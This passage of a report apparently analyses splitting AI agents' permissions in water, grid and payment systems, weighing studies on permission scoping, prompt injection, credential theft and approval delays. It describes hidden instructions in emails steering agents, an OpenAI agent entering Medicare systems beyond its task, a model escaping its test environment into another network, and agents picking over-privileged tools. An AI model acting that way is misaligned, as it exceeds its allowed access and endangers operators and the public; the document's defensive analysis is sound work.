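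If nothing goes wrong in *n* independent runs, a rough upper limit on the true failure rate, with 95% confidence, is 3/*n*. For 1,416 runs this is about 0.2%, which agrees with the researchers' estimate that the rules hold at least 99.8% of the time. An attacker would look for an input that breaks the rules, so the failure rate under attack could be higher. The comparison of runs with and without the layer is stronger evidence, because it shows that the protection came from the software around the model. Mylonas and colleagues' four rules held for every model they tried, whereas in another test they cite, on a simulated nuclear plant, added guardrails helped some models more than others.

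The experiment shows that a language model can be useful in a control room without the power to act, but the safety of each action still depends on the person who approves it. The experiment did not use real switches or test whether operators would approve the right actions.

### Caps on value and volume

A company can limit how much an agent does even when the agent must be able to act on its own. Peter Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England, discusses options in a personal post on Bank Underground, including registering every wallet an agent controls, restricting what the money may buy, capping the value or number of payments, and preparing a way to cut off agents in a high-risk situation. One of his examples is a journalist's agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking. A $10 cap would have stopped the purchase, however the agent interpreted its instructions.

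The most a capped agent can lose depends on how long the problem goes unnoticed. If the water company allows payments of up to £5,000, at most 20 times a day, and takes three days to notice a fault, the largest possible loss is

£5,000 × 20 × 3 = £300,000.

Ten agents with the same limits could lose £3 million between them, so the company also needs a cap on their combined spending. Surapani and colleagues describe this problem of permitted actions adding up.

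Caps work better for payments than for machinery. A £5,000 payment usually does about half the harm of a £10,000 one, but opening one small valve at the wrong moment can be as dangerous as opening several. Limiting how fast a pump may change speed could still be useful, since it gives an engineer time to intervene.

Denton calls such controls "reversible unhobbling", meaning that they give an AI system a useful tool that people can take back. A regulator can relax the caps if fears about agents turn out to be exaggerated. This flexibility also makes caps a weak boundary, because a manager who finds one inconvenient can raise it.

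### A test of permissions for each task

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested whether software can work out which permissions a task needs. Noyan used 600 invented tasks at an invented company with six departments. Each task was labeled with the permissions it required, out of 15 that included reading a database and sending an email outside the company. Noyan used 500 tasks for training and the other 100 for testing.

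The system sets a fixed ceiling on each department's agents, limiting them to the permissions the department might ever need. A classifier then reads the task description and predicts which of those permissions the task requires. A short list of prohibitions removes one permission from any dangerous pair. For example, in most departments an agent that can read the database may not also make web requests, since the two together would let it send company records to an outside site.

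Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model by current standards, as the classifier. He compared it with a simple word-counting method (TF-IDF with logistic regression) and with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six examples in its prompt. Each permission carried 3, 2 or 1 points according to its risk, and the points for all permissions totaled 31.

| | Word counting | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa-large |
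|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one unneeded permission | 33% | 42% | 23% |
| Average risk points from unneeded permissions | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.63 |

The word-counting method did better than Haiku on both measures only because it tended to refuse permissions in general, including ones that tasks needed.

For the full system, Noyan used a stricter setting of RoBERTa-large and measured how many of the 31 points each part removed.

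| Controls in use | Risk points left per task | Share of risk points removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 0% |
| Department ceiling | 22.35 | 27.9% |
| Ceiling and classifier | 4.85 | 84.4% |
| Ceiling, classifier and prohibitions | 4.85 | 84.4% |

A job title is therefore a poor guide to which permissions an agent needs for a particular task. But the 84.4% does not measure the share of attacks the system would stop, because Noyan ran no live attacks and the figure also gives credit for removing permissions that tasks needed. No version of the classifier met the standard he had set beforehand for use in a real company. An attacker who can influence the task description could also cause the classifier to grant too many permissions.

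The prohibitions are the closest thing in the system to a partition, but they seem to add nothing, because the classifier never granted a prohibited pair. But when Noyan assumed that an attacker had bypassed the classifier, the prohibitions removed between 11.5% and 13.6% of the risk points in three departments and none in the other three.

Those figures probably understate the effect of banning combinations. In the engineering department, the rule against combining database access with web requests lowered the total from 26 points to 23. But an attacker needs both permissions to send the database's contents to a website, so removing either one prevents this completely. The scoring misses this because it adds up permissions one by one. It would also show no improvement if a company moved two dangerous permissions from one agent to two separate agents, as a partition does. A better test would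 count how many harmful sequences of actions remain possible.

### One grid operator's permissions, before and after

Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes a system that his company, OATI, built with the California ISO, which runs most of California's grid. Every day, the ISO receives more than 500 new requests to take power stations out of service and another 200 for transmission lines. Each night, agents check more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes. They also look up procedures and watch critical outages. Human reviewers see the evidence and make the final decision. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it shows that agents can be useful without controlling any switches.

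A less careful operator might give one agent a senior engineer's account. The table shows that agent's access before the partition and the access of the two agents that replace it.

| System | Before: one agent | After: planning agent | After: control-room agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and outage requests | Read and write | Reads them and drafts replies | None |
| Outage schedule | Read and write | Proposes entries | Reads approved entries |
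| Live measurements and alarms | Read | Reads an hourly copy | Read |
| Grid simulator | Run | Runs it on the copy | Run |
| Orders for reserve power | Write, without limit | Places orders up to a daily cap | None |
| Switches on power lines | Write | None | Proposes one of a fixed set of switching programs |
| Activity logs | Read and write | None | None |
| Agents' own permissions | Write | None | None |

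Suppose a contractor's emailed request to work on line 12 contains a hidden instruction to open the switches on line 14. The original agent mistakes the instruction for a legitimate command and has the access to carry it out. After the partition, the planning agent may make the same mistake, but it has no access to the switches. The worst it can do to the grid directly is propose a false outage, which a planning engineer must then approve.

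The approved schedule crosses to the control room as a line number, a start time and an end time. It contains no free text, so it cannot carry a hidden instruction. The control-room agent works from live alarms. Staff can work in a similar way with an assistant from the research institute EPRI (2026), which answers plain-English questions about alarms and the network. If line 14 becomes overloaded, the agent runs the simulator and proposes a switching program. The operator sees the simulator's figures and approves or refuses. The program then independently checks the line's state before it acts. A false outage that the planning engineer missed would still reach the control room.

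Several choices in the table follow the official guidance. The OT network pushes its measurements out to the planning agent. The software that checks each request writes the logs. Neither agent can write to them or change its own permissions, so an agent that misbehaves can't hide what it did.

Under this partition, the planning agent can still both read email from outsiders and buy reserve power, so a false message could lead it to waste money. The operator relies on the daily cap to limit that loss, but could also give purchasing to a third agent that never sees email. Each extra agent, though, means another handover to design and maintain.

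The proposal for structural separation would add a rule about other companies and networks. If the same group also ran a gas network, neither of these agents could hold credentials for it, so the gas network would need its own agents. The table would not change, because it does not include those other systems. An inspector would therefore have to examine credentials across the whole group.

### Which designs deserve the word "structural"

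Structural separation restricts what an agent may hold or reach, which excludes many of these designs. A payment cap is a behavioural restriction, even though software enforces it, because it limits how an agent uses access it already holds. Per-task permissions do restrict what access an agent holds, but the right task description can give it access to both sides of the boundary. Separation is structural only if no task, approval or record of good behaviour entitles an agent to both.

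Designs also differ in how hard they are to undo. The table ranks them from easiest to hardest, though the order of neighbouring rows is debatable and would depend on the company.

| Design | What it takes to undo it | Structural? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Editing a sentence | No |
| Cap on value or volume | Changing a number | No |
| Access by task or for a limited time | Describing the task differently or extending the time | No |
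| Human approval of each action | A decision to stop asking | No |
| Separate credentials, with a ban on combining them | Issuing a new credential | Yes, but fragile |
| No agent may write, and fixed programs act | Creating a new route for commands | Yes, for the actions it covers |
| Separate networks with a one-way link | Installing new equipment | Yes |
| Separate organisations | A new contract, a merger or a change in the law | Yes |

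Separate credentials are the weakest form of structural separation because one administrator may be able to reverse them. At Microsoft, each team that owns a tool decides who may use it. When the company adopted this arrangement, the typical time to change a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and an approved change takes effect in under 30 seconds. This is convenient for staff, but a boundary that people can change in a day does little to stop a manager in a hurry. The arrangement also leaves unclear who watches for dangerous combinations across tools. A company could slow permission changes by requiring consent from the teams on both sides of the boundary, or from someone outside the business unit that wants the exception.

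Removing every agent's ability to write is sturdier because engineers could undo it only by building a route for agents' commands to reach the equipment, which other staff would probably notice. The protection depends on how little the fixed programs let agents do. A program that restarts one named pump gives an agent very little power, while one that runs any command it receives would restore all the access the design removed.

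The boundary between separate networks can be physical. A data diode carries data from one network to another but cannot carry anything back. If a water company used one to send data from its historian, the database that records plant operations, to its office network, giving an agent on the office network access to the pumps would require installing another connection, not just changing the agent's permissions.

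Permissions can also be divided between separate organisations, so that the people who want an exception to an agent's limits can't grant it alone. An independent system operator such as PJM has this advantage over a department within a utility. Organisational separation does not ensure technical separation, because two companies could still buy agents from the same supplier or give the same contractor access to both their systems.

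The strongest design does not work for every system. Sensor readings can flow in one direction, so a data diode suits them. But a payment system has to receive an instruction and send back a confirmation, so the link between the agent and the bank cannot be one-way. Finance will therefore have to rely more on credentials and caps, which are the easiest designs to relax.

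## Which failures a partition would contain

The first two premises of the case for separation are that one agent can spread a failure across several systems and that a boundary would stop most such failures. How well these premises hold depends on the type of failure.

The table covers six kinds of failure at the water company after it replaces its single agent with two, each with its own credentials. The ticket agent reads tickets, email and exported sensor records, and writes advice and work orders. The pump agent sets pump speeds from live readings.

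| Failure | What the partition stops | What it only delays | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | A wrong ticket changing a pump directly | The same mistake when it reaches an engineer as advice | Mistakes the pump agent makes from its own readings |
| Instruction hidden in data | Text in an email steering the pumps | An instruction that travels on in a work order | Misuse of tickets and email |
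| Stolen credential | Use of the ticket agent's credential on the pumps | A thief who goes looking for a second credential | Theft of an administrator's credential |
| Agent exceeding its task | Misuse of access the agent no longer holds | An agent that searches for a way round the boundary | Overreach on one side |
| Fault in a shared model | A bad input on one side reaching the other agent | A faulty update, if the company installs it on one side first | Both agents failing on their own inputs |
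| Outside attacker's agent | Use of a company agent as a bridge to the pumps | An intruder who has to find another route | Attacks on equipment that is open to the internet |

### Mistakes and drift

Suppose a contractor reports a noise in pump 3 when he means pump 2. The original agent would have slowed pump 3 by itself. The ticket agent can make the same mistake, but it can only recommend the change to an engineer. If the engineer catches nine in ten such errors, the other one still reaches the pump, a little later than before. The partition ensures that someone reviews the change, but it relies on the engineer to catch the error.

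A partition would not prevent mistakes that involve only the pumps. The agent that Dhanasekar and Moskovitz imagined draining a tank needed no access to tickets. CISA and its partners warn of a more gradual failure, in which a process model drifts until its predictions no longer match the plant. A pump agent might serve a district well for two years, then run the pipes at too high a pressure every night after a new housing estate changes when people use water. The partition could even delay discovery of the problem, because complaints about burst pipes arrive as tickets, which the pump agent can't see.

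### Instructions hidden in data

A partition is more effective against prompt injection, because outsiders can write to the ticket system but not to the pump sensors. It also doesn't rely on the ticket agent to recognise hostile messages, which agents do badly.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examines four widely used open-source agents that run on their users' own computers and can read files, send email and install add-ons. It compares the language model to an untrusted user, and the software that runs the model's tools to the core of the operating system, which decides what that user may do. All four agents put trusted and untrusted text into the same context, so the model receives its owner's request and a stranger's email together. The agents usually also give the model written security guidance, but later text can override it. In all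 four, the controls on file access run with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text. An operating system would separate the two so that a failure in one did not disable the other.

Pirch and colleagues studied personal assistants with thousands of add-ons and found that several of their protections failed even against attackers with modest capabilities. They also found that established techniques such as isolation and privilege separation could mitigate many of the flaws, though some of what these agents can do remains insecure by design. An agent in a control room would be less exposed, but the findings still support the idea behind a partition, which is to assume that outside text will sometimes fool the agent that reads it and to limit what that agent can then do.

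A partition would still leave room for harm. A hidden instruction could make an agent that handles repair tickets mark an urgent pump repair as complete. No crew goes out, and the pump fails two weeks later. The partition would still count as intact, because the agent never had access to the pump.

### Stolen credentials

Before the partition, a thief with the ticket agent's credential could read the company's email and run its pumps; afterwards, the thief could reach only the office systems. The benefit is large because attackers who get into a network usually look for credentials with more access than their holders need. *AI Attacks on OT*, a December 2026 post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, relays a finding by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that such credentials help attackers' AI agents once they are inside, as do flat networks, which have no internal zones. It also cites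 a Microsoft report on a group that used an AI agent and in several cases had privileged access to a victim's cloud systems within three hours of first contact.

Two agents also mean two credentials to steal. If each has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, and the thefts are independent, the company has about a 4% chance of losing at least one and a 0.04% chance of losing both.

| | One agent | Two agents |
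|---|---|---|
| Chance that a thief gets at least one credential | 2% | 3.96% |
| Chance that a thief can reach both sides | 2% | 0.04% |

Credential thefts would be slightly more common, but thefts that give access to both sides would be 50 times rarer. This improvement disappears if one administrator's account can issue both credentials, because a thief would target that account. Partitioning agents also doesn't change what human engineers can access, and some of them may have access to both sides.

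### Agents that exceed their task

An agent can exceed its task using access it already has. For example, an agent told to maintain pump pressure might also change the chemical dosing. A partition prevents this only if it separates the agent from the dosing controls. An agent can also try to gain access that nobody gave it, and a serious case came to light in Australia in September 2026.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) says the agent was working on a health research task. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based on news reports and OpenAI's own account, says it reached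 four government systems in all. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs, and notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

The harm seems to have been small. The prime minister said that nobody believed at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). In its own review, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*).

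Partitioning all of the Australian government's own agents would not have changed the breach, because the agent belonged to OpenAI and had no permissions in the government's systems that a partition could divide. The most direct remedy is for the developer to keep agents under test away from other people's networks. The US guidance that Johnson describes asks for this, but it came out in October. In another escape that July, according to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a model left its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network.

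Against the kind of overreach in these incidents, a network with no path to the pumps is a much better barrier than a missing password. A company that separates its agents by credentials alone is assuming that an agent without a credential will stay out. Most agents probably will, most of the time, but the Medicare agent got into systems nobody had given it access to, and the water company's ticket agent would start much closer to the pumps than the Medicare agent was to those systems.

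### How separate permissions combine

So far each agent has failed by itself, but failures can also pass between agents that each comply with the rules. Parisel identified two gaps in permission reviews that allow this. He calls them gatekeeping, where an agent can approve access it doesn't have itself, and composition, where an agent's reach includes the permissions of other agents it can influence.

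In his theory of least autonomy, one agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, such as an entry in a queue, or if the two can exchange messages. The analysis excludes links whose potential reach is below a threshold the company chooses, then maps the remaining links and follows every path. An agent's "effective autonomy" is the actions it can take itself plus those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others.

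The water company can apply this to four systems. Its office agent has access to ticketing and purchasing, and its plant agent has access to pumps and chemical dosing. The number of systems each agent can affect depends on what passes between the agents, so a credential check that finds two systems each doesn't establish that the partition is sound.

| What passes between the agents | Office agent's reach | Plant agent's reach |
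|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| The plant agent acts, unchecked, on work orders that the office agent writes | 4 | 2 |
| Each agent acts, unchecked, on the other's messages | 4 | 4 |

In the second row, a false ticket can affect all four systems, just as it could when one agent had access to all of them, so the partition has lost most of its protection against false tickets. A thief with the office agent's credential would still have to work through the plant agent instead of commanding the pumps directly.

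Checking the handover restores part of the partition's benefit. If an engineer reads each work order and catches 90% of the bad ones, a failure in the office agent affects an average of 2 + 2 × 10% = 2.2 systems. Parisel's model would still count four because it does not represent conditional approvals. Companies can use it as a worst-case screen to decide where to look, but Parisel says a positive result does not show that anyone could carry out the whole chain of actions.

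Longer chains are harder to spot. Suppose the company bans direct contact between the office agent and the plant agent, but a third agent reads work orders and writes the maintenance timetable, which the plant agent follows. A false ticket can become a false work order, then a false timetable entry, then a stopped pump. Parisel warns that limiting direct links between two domains does not rule out paths like this one, so the company has to recheck the whole map whenever any permissions change.

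Requiring one agent to approve another's access can fail in two ways. The approver may also influence what the other agent does with its access, and so gain the use of access it was never supposed to have. Or the agent seeking approval may influence the approver. The plant agent might need a compliance agent's approval before each change in dosing, while the compliance agent relies on a report the plant agent wrote. Although the two agents formally share the decision, the plant agent can get approval for whatever its report supports, even when the report is wrong.

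Parisel also offers a way to measure how widely one agent's access is spread. He arranges an organisation's systems in a tree, with the whole organisation at the top (depth 0), its divisions at depth 1, and so on down. The distance between two systems is

*F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1),

where *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both and *F* is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. If the tickets and the pumps belong to different divisions, only the whole company contains both, so *D* = 0. With *F* = 1.75, their distance is 0.875. Two pumps at one station, three levels down, are only about 0.014 apart. In Parisel's invented example, no agent may hold or influence systems more than 0.5 apart. The same limit at the water company would allow an agent to run both pumps but not to combine pumps with tickets. It amounts to a partition with a number attached, and it covers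 influence as well as credentials.

The measure has a serious gap for infrastructure. Its sensitivity labels cover secrecy and the accuracy of data, but not physical safety or whether a service keeps running. It also assigns zero distance between reading a pump's speed and destroying its settings, because both involve the same system. A water company would have to extend the measure itself to cover these dangers.

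### When both agents fail at once

A common-cause failure can hit both agents even if nothing passes between them, just as a recession hits both sides of a ring-fenced bank.

Suppose each agent fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same day with probability 1% × 1% = 0.01%, or about once in 27 years. Now suppose that a fifth of each agent's failures come from a shared cause that hits both. Shared failures happen on 0.2% of days. Each agent also has failures of its own on 0.8% of days, and these coincide by chance 0.8% × 0.8% = 0.0064% of the time. The total is

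0.2 × 1% + (0.8 × 1%)² ≈ 0.206%,

or about once in 16 months. Each agent is as reliable as before, but joint failures are about 20 times as common. Nearly all of them now come from the shared cause, so making the agents' separate failures rarer would hardly help.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both fail on a given day |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 0.06% |
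| 20% | 0.21% |
| 50% | 0.50% |
| All | 1% |

Even a 1% share doubles the rate. These figures are invented, and nobody has good measurements of the share for agents in real infrastructure. The share would probably be high for two agents that run on the same model. The company could not measure it in a few months of operation, because joint failures would be rare even at a 20% share.

The partition still helps. When one agent runs both sides, any of its failures can affect both (the bottom row of the table). Using two agents with a fifth of their failures in common reduces the days when a failure can affect both sides from 1% to about 0.2%. However, there is a failure somewhere on about 1.8% of days instead of 1%, because either agent can fail. This is worthwhile if losing both sides together is much worse than losing either, as it would be if staff needed the ticket system to organise repairs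 to the pumps.

How well a partition contains a shared fault depends on what triggers the fault. Suppose two agents run on the same model, one reading email and the other controlling pumps, and a certain phrase makes the model ignore its instructions. If the phrase arrives in an email, the partition keeps it from the pump agent, which reads only numbers from sensors. But the partition doesn't help if the model's supplier sends every customer a faulty update or its servers go down, because both agents then fail without anything crossing the boundary.

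The company could also address such faults by installing each update on the ticket agent a week before the pump agent, or by buying the two agents' models from different suppliers. Different models would not remove every shared cause, since both agents may still use the same add-on, cloud provider or login system. Pirch and colleagues cite a count by the security service VirusTotal of hundreds of malicious add-ons for one popular agent in February 2026. Still, if a second supplier cut the common share from 20% to 5%, joint failures would fall by more than two thirds, a bigger gain than most changes to the boundary itself could bring.

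Shared faults can also affect organisations that have no dealings with each other. If a rule barred any agent from acting in both a water company and a power company, the companies would still comply if their separate agents ran on the same model. A bad update to that model would then reach both companies at the same time.

### Attackers from outside

Attackers did not need an AI agent on the utility's side to attack US water systems in 2026. They hit hundreds of systems in at least 12 states, according to *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026). Much of the affected equipment should not have been on the internet, had a default password or none, and was not segmented from the rest of the network. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that attacks over six months caused pressure loss and flooding at utilities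 in at least seven states.

Partitioning the utilities' agents would have done almost nothing here, because a utility could still have lost control of a pump that anyone could reach from the internet. Segmenting their networks would have helped, and a serious partition requires it, but a small utility can segment its networks and change its passwords even if it has no agents.

Booz Allen, a US consultancy and defence contractor, has tested AI models as attackers on a network with internal boundaries. The test network, in a Virginia laboratory, had hundreds of IT and OT devices arranged in layered zones like those of a working factory. Pogorelec reports that frontier models achieved all eight of the company's attack goals and, in the last test, took control of a robotic arm and moved it. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over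 16 minutes. The test rules required the models to wait for a person's approval before any physical action.

Firewalls, segmentation and security software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, and a local setting on one machine blocked a remote attempt to start a motor. But the models often changed their approach or found another route. The plant's layout also helped them, because a single gateway had open connections to 14 devices across both production areas, and controlling it gave access to all of them. A partition between two agents would fail in the same way if both sent their commands through one gateway.

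The models attacked the plant's equipment directly, so dividing the permissions of the plant's own agents would at most have closed off one possible route. The test is better evidence of how well boundaries hold up in general, and it weakens the second premise for this kind of failure. One laboratory network can't show how often attackers would get as far in a real plant, and Booz Allen has a commercial interest because it sells cyber defence. But there is also independent evidence of such models' skill. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the UK AI Security Institute's most difficult cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks.

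Boundaries between office and plant networks sometimes hold. In an intrusion that the security company Dragos reported in May 2026, attackers used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government organisations, and the AI identified a water-sector system as a route to physical controls. The attackers failed to breach the operational technology (OT) network, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). They had no earlier experience with such targets, so the case shows that the boundary can stop AI-assisted beginners. It is weaker evidence about experts or the stronger models released since.

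Most attackers are still exploiting old weaknesses. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". A CISA alert of 30 November said that the tactics are not new either, but that agents change the speed and scale of attacks. Ampyx Cyber concludes that operators should put their control systems behind one closely managed entry point, because they can rarely install security fixes as fast as attackers now move. The post cites a count of 134,000 industrial control systems that anyone can reach over the internet. For the owner of one of these, closing that access would prevent more harm than any arrangement of its own agents. Once that access is closed, the entry point becomes the main concern, as the gateway was in Booz Allen's test, and divisions behind it matter more.

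### What partial containment is worth

The Medicare breach, the US water attacks and Booz Allen's test did not depend on an operator's own agents. Few operators have yet given agents control of equipment, which partly explains this, so the record will probably look different in a few years. For now, the second premise is well supported by reasoning and by experiments on single agents, but hardly at all by real incidents.

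Whether a partition would stop "most" failures that cross from one system to another, as the premise assumes, depends heavily on what share of them go through the company's own agents. Suppose it stops 80% of the crossings that go through those agents and 10% of the rest. If four fifths of all crossings go through the agents, the partition stops 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 10% = 66% of the total. If only one fifth do, it stops 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. In the earlier example, crossings cost the water company £4 million in an average year, so the partition would be worth about £2.6 million a year in the first case and just under £1 million in the second. The partition becomes more valuable as a company gives its agents more to do, because a larger share of crossings then goes through them.

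Defenders of partitions can reply that 24% is still worth having, and that a count of crossings leaves out two other benefits. The first is that a partition limits the damage from failures it does not prevent. If a hijacked agent can reach two systems instead of four, the loss may fall by more than half, because essential services back each other up. A town can cope with a day without mains water if the power is on and lorries can bring supplies, but losing water and power together is much harder to manage. This is a good argument for putting boundaries, even imperfect ones, between systems that back each other up. The argument is weaker for shared faults, which can take out both systems however well the company has separated them.

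The second benefit of a partition is that it gives staff time to notice an intruder, who has to find another route, or a false instruction, which has to get past an engineer. It also makes warnings clearer, because any attempt by an agent that handles only tickets to reach the pumps is a reason to raise the alarm. If the same agent were allowed to use both, software would have to judge whether a particular pump command looked suspicious. Attackers' agents are often easy to notice at present. In one case that Ampyx Cyber cites from Google, an agent tested 27 permissions in 23 seconds. The NCSC expects such agents to get stealthier.

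Whether the extra time is enough depends on how fast the defenders act. Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* describes an exercise in which a conventional security team took 45 minutes after the first alert to get its commander's approval for a response, while the simulated attacker took full control of the network's accounts in six minutes. A boundary would have had to delay the attacker by more than 39 minutes for the approval to come first. The exercise was research for one of the company's own products, and other teams may well be quicker, but the attacker would still have been faster even if the exercise considerably exaggerated the gap.

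The water company could close most of that gap by letting software cut the link between office and plant as soon as an agent tries to cross it. The company can do this only if the pumps run safely without the link and it is willing to accept some false alarms. If a manager has to approve the cut first, a boundary that delays an attacker by 15 minutes may not change the outcome.

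## What a partition would cost in capability

The fourth premise of the case for separation is that the losses from the boundary would be smaller than the harm it prevents. Much of the loss is work the agents no longer do, or do more slowly. When the water company replaces its single agent with a ticket agent and a pump agent, some tasks fail because neither agent has all the access the task requires, and others wait for an engineer. Some faults go unnoticed because each agent sees only part of the evidence. Economists would call these lost economies of scope. Staff must also spend time deciding what each agent may access.

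The best measurements of these losses come from research published in 2026 on office tasks, coding agents and volunteers, not from water or power companies.

### Tasks that fail for want of a permission

The largest measured loss comes from Noyan's test of permissions for each task. His full system withheld at least one needed permission from 23 of the 100 test tasks. An agent with such a task must ask a person for the missing permission or give up. Claude Haiku 4.5, which granted permissions more freely, withheld a needed one from 11%. Noyan had set a target of below 10% beforehand.

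Those failures come from predicting permissions from a task description, which a partition doesn't have to do. Noyan's bans on pairs of permissions are more like a partition. He tested the bans without the classifier, by applying them to everything a department's agents might ever need.

| Department | Legitimate tasks blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 9 of 150 | 6% |
| Security | 20 of 90 | 22% |
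| Data and Analytics | 28 of 90 | 31% |
| Three other departments | 0 of 270 | 0% |

Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not need both capabilities in the banned pair. Agents in Data and Analytics, for instance, could read uploaded files and make web requests. The ban removed web requests, so 28 tasks that needed the web failed, although none needed an uploaded file.

A company could avoid nearly all of this loss by giving the two permissions to different agents. Tasks that needed the web would go to the agent with web access, and only one of the 57 tasks would be left without an agent that could do it. Noyan prefers to let one agent keep both permissions and to block the second only after a task has used the first. He has not tested this, and it would not be a partition, because one agent would still hold both permissions.

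The count of one is probably too low for a real company, because Noyan exempted departments whose written policy called for a banned pair, such as one where analysts fetch outside data to add to internal reports. A partition would break these workflows.

Two smaller experiments found less of a loss. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested software that checks each proposed action against the user's restrictions and the agent's earlier steps. In 120 hostile runs, one agent carried out 52 forbidden actions without the software and 6 with it. The number of legitimate tasks it completed, out of 120, fell about 4%, from 104 to 100. A second agent had almost the same results. This shows that a control can block most unsafe actions without blocking much useful work, although the software is not a partition.

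*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compares broad permissions with permissions cut to fit the task, in 96 runs of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. With the narrower permissions, the share of attacks that succeeded fell by 58 percentage points in one version of the test and 33 in the other. The model completed about as many tasks as it did with broad permissions. But the test could have missed a substantial loss, because the margin of error was dozens of points in either direction and the model never completed some of the tasks under either set of permissions.

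### Access that agents use but do not need

Agents could lose some access without losing capability, because they often use more than a task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, ToolPrivBench, that gives an agent a task and six simulated tools, three with ordinary access and three with more than the task needs. To change an employee's manager, for example, the agent can use the normal personnel form or write directly to the company's database. Of the 11 agents tested, 6 chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of the 544 scenarios.

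Any of the six tools can do the job, but the first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error. The benchmark counts a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. The rate of over-privileged choices ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B. Errors caused much of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 it switched to a powerful tool after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 it switched after trying two.

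Infrastructure tasks had some of the highest rates, such as 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2. "Infrastructure" here means cloud servers, connected devices and security operations, not pumps or power lines.

Yang and colleagues built the scenarios so that the ordinary tools were always sufficient, which means a company could in principle have removed every powerful tool without losing any tasks. Because of that design, the 30% figure does not estimate how much access a real company could remove. The study is more useful as a warning against setting permissions by logging what an agent uses, since a company that did this would see the powerful tools in regular use and wrongly conclude that the agent needs them.

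An agent may also fail to finish a task with the tools it has left. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models and recorded how many tasks each one finished. In one version, they kept all six tools available but labelled each with its level of access and told the model to prefer the lowest. The table gives results for four of the models.

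| Model | Finished, no guidance | Of all tasks, finished without a powerful tool | Finished, with labels and instruction | Of all tasks, finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96% | 19% | 90% | 51% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93% | 6% | 88% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 51% | 68% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 12% | 23% | 20% |

For the first two models, the guidance lowered task completion by about five points and greatly increased the share of tasks finished with ordinary access. Labels without the instruction had less effect. With only the labels, most models tried more of the ordinary tools first but often used a powerful one in the end.

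Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. A second call would always have worked, so it could have finished nearly all the tasks it left undone. Before a water company blames a boundary for lost work, it should check that its software retries after a temporary error, which takes little work to add. All eight models tested predate GPT-6, and newer models may retry more readily.

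### The time that approvals take

Under the partition, the ticket agent can only advise, and an engineer has to read the advice. Hossain and colleagues also measured how long such decisions take. They asked each of 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Median decision time | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests refused |
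|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 16 seconds | 55% | 8% |
| The exact details of the action | 23 seconds | 43% | 10% |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 39 seconds | 33% | 13% |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 33 seconds | 24% | 14% |

The most informative prompts cut bad approvals by more than half, but decisions took about twice as long and people turned down more legitimate work. The difference in approvals between the last two rows could be due to chance. Half the requests the volunteers saw were forbidden. An engineer who sees one a month would probably refuse fewer requests of every kind, including forbidden ones.

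At 33 seconds each, 100 recommendations would take 55 minutes of an engineer's day. If the engineer checks the queue every 15 minutes, each recommendation also waits an average of seven and a half minutes before review begins. That delay matters a lot for a burst main, though hardly at all for a worn bearing. The pump agent should therefore be able to respond to a sudden loss of pressure without asking the engineer. A partition allows this because the agent works from its own readings.

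Users also tend to relax their oversight when an agent needs frequent approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, some because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, reports that how closely software practitioners watched their agents depended on the risk, their trust in the agent, and how much time and energy they had.

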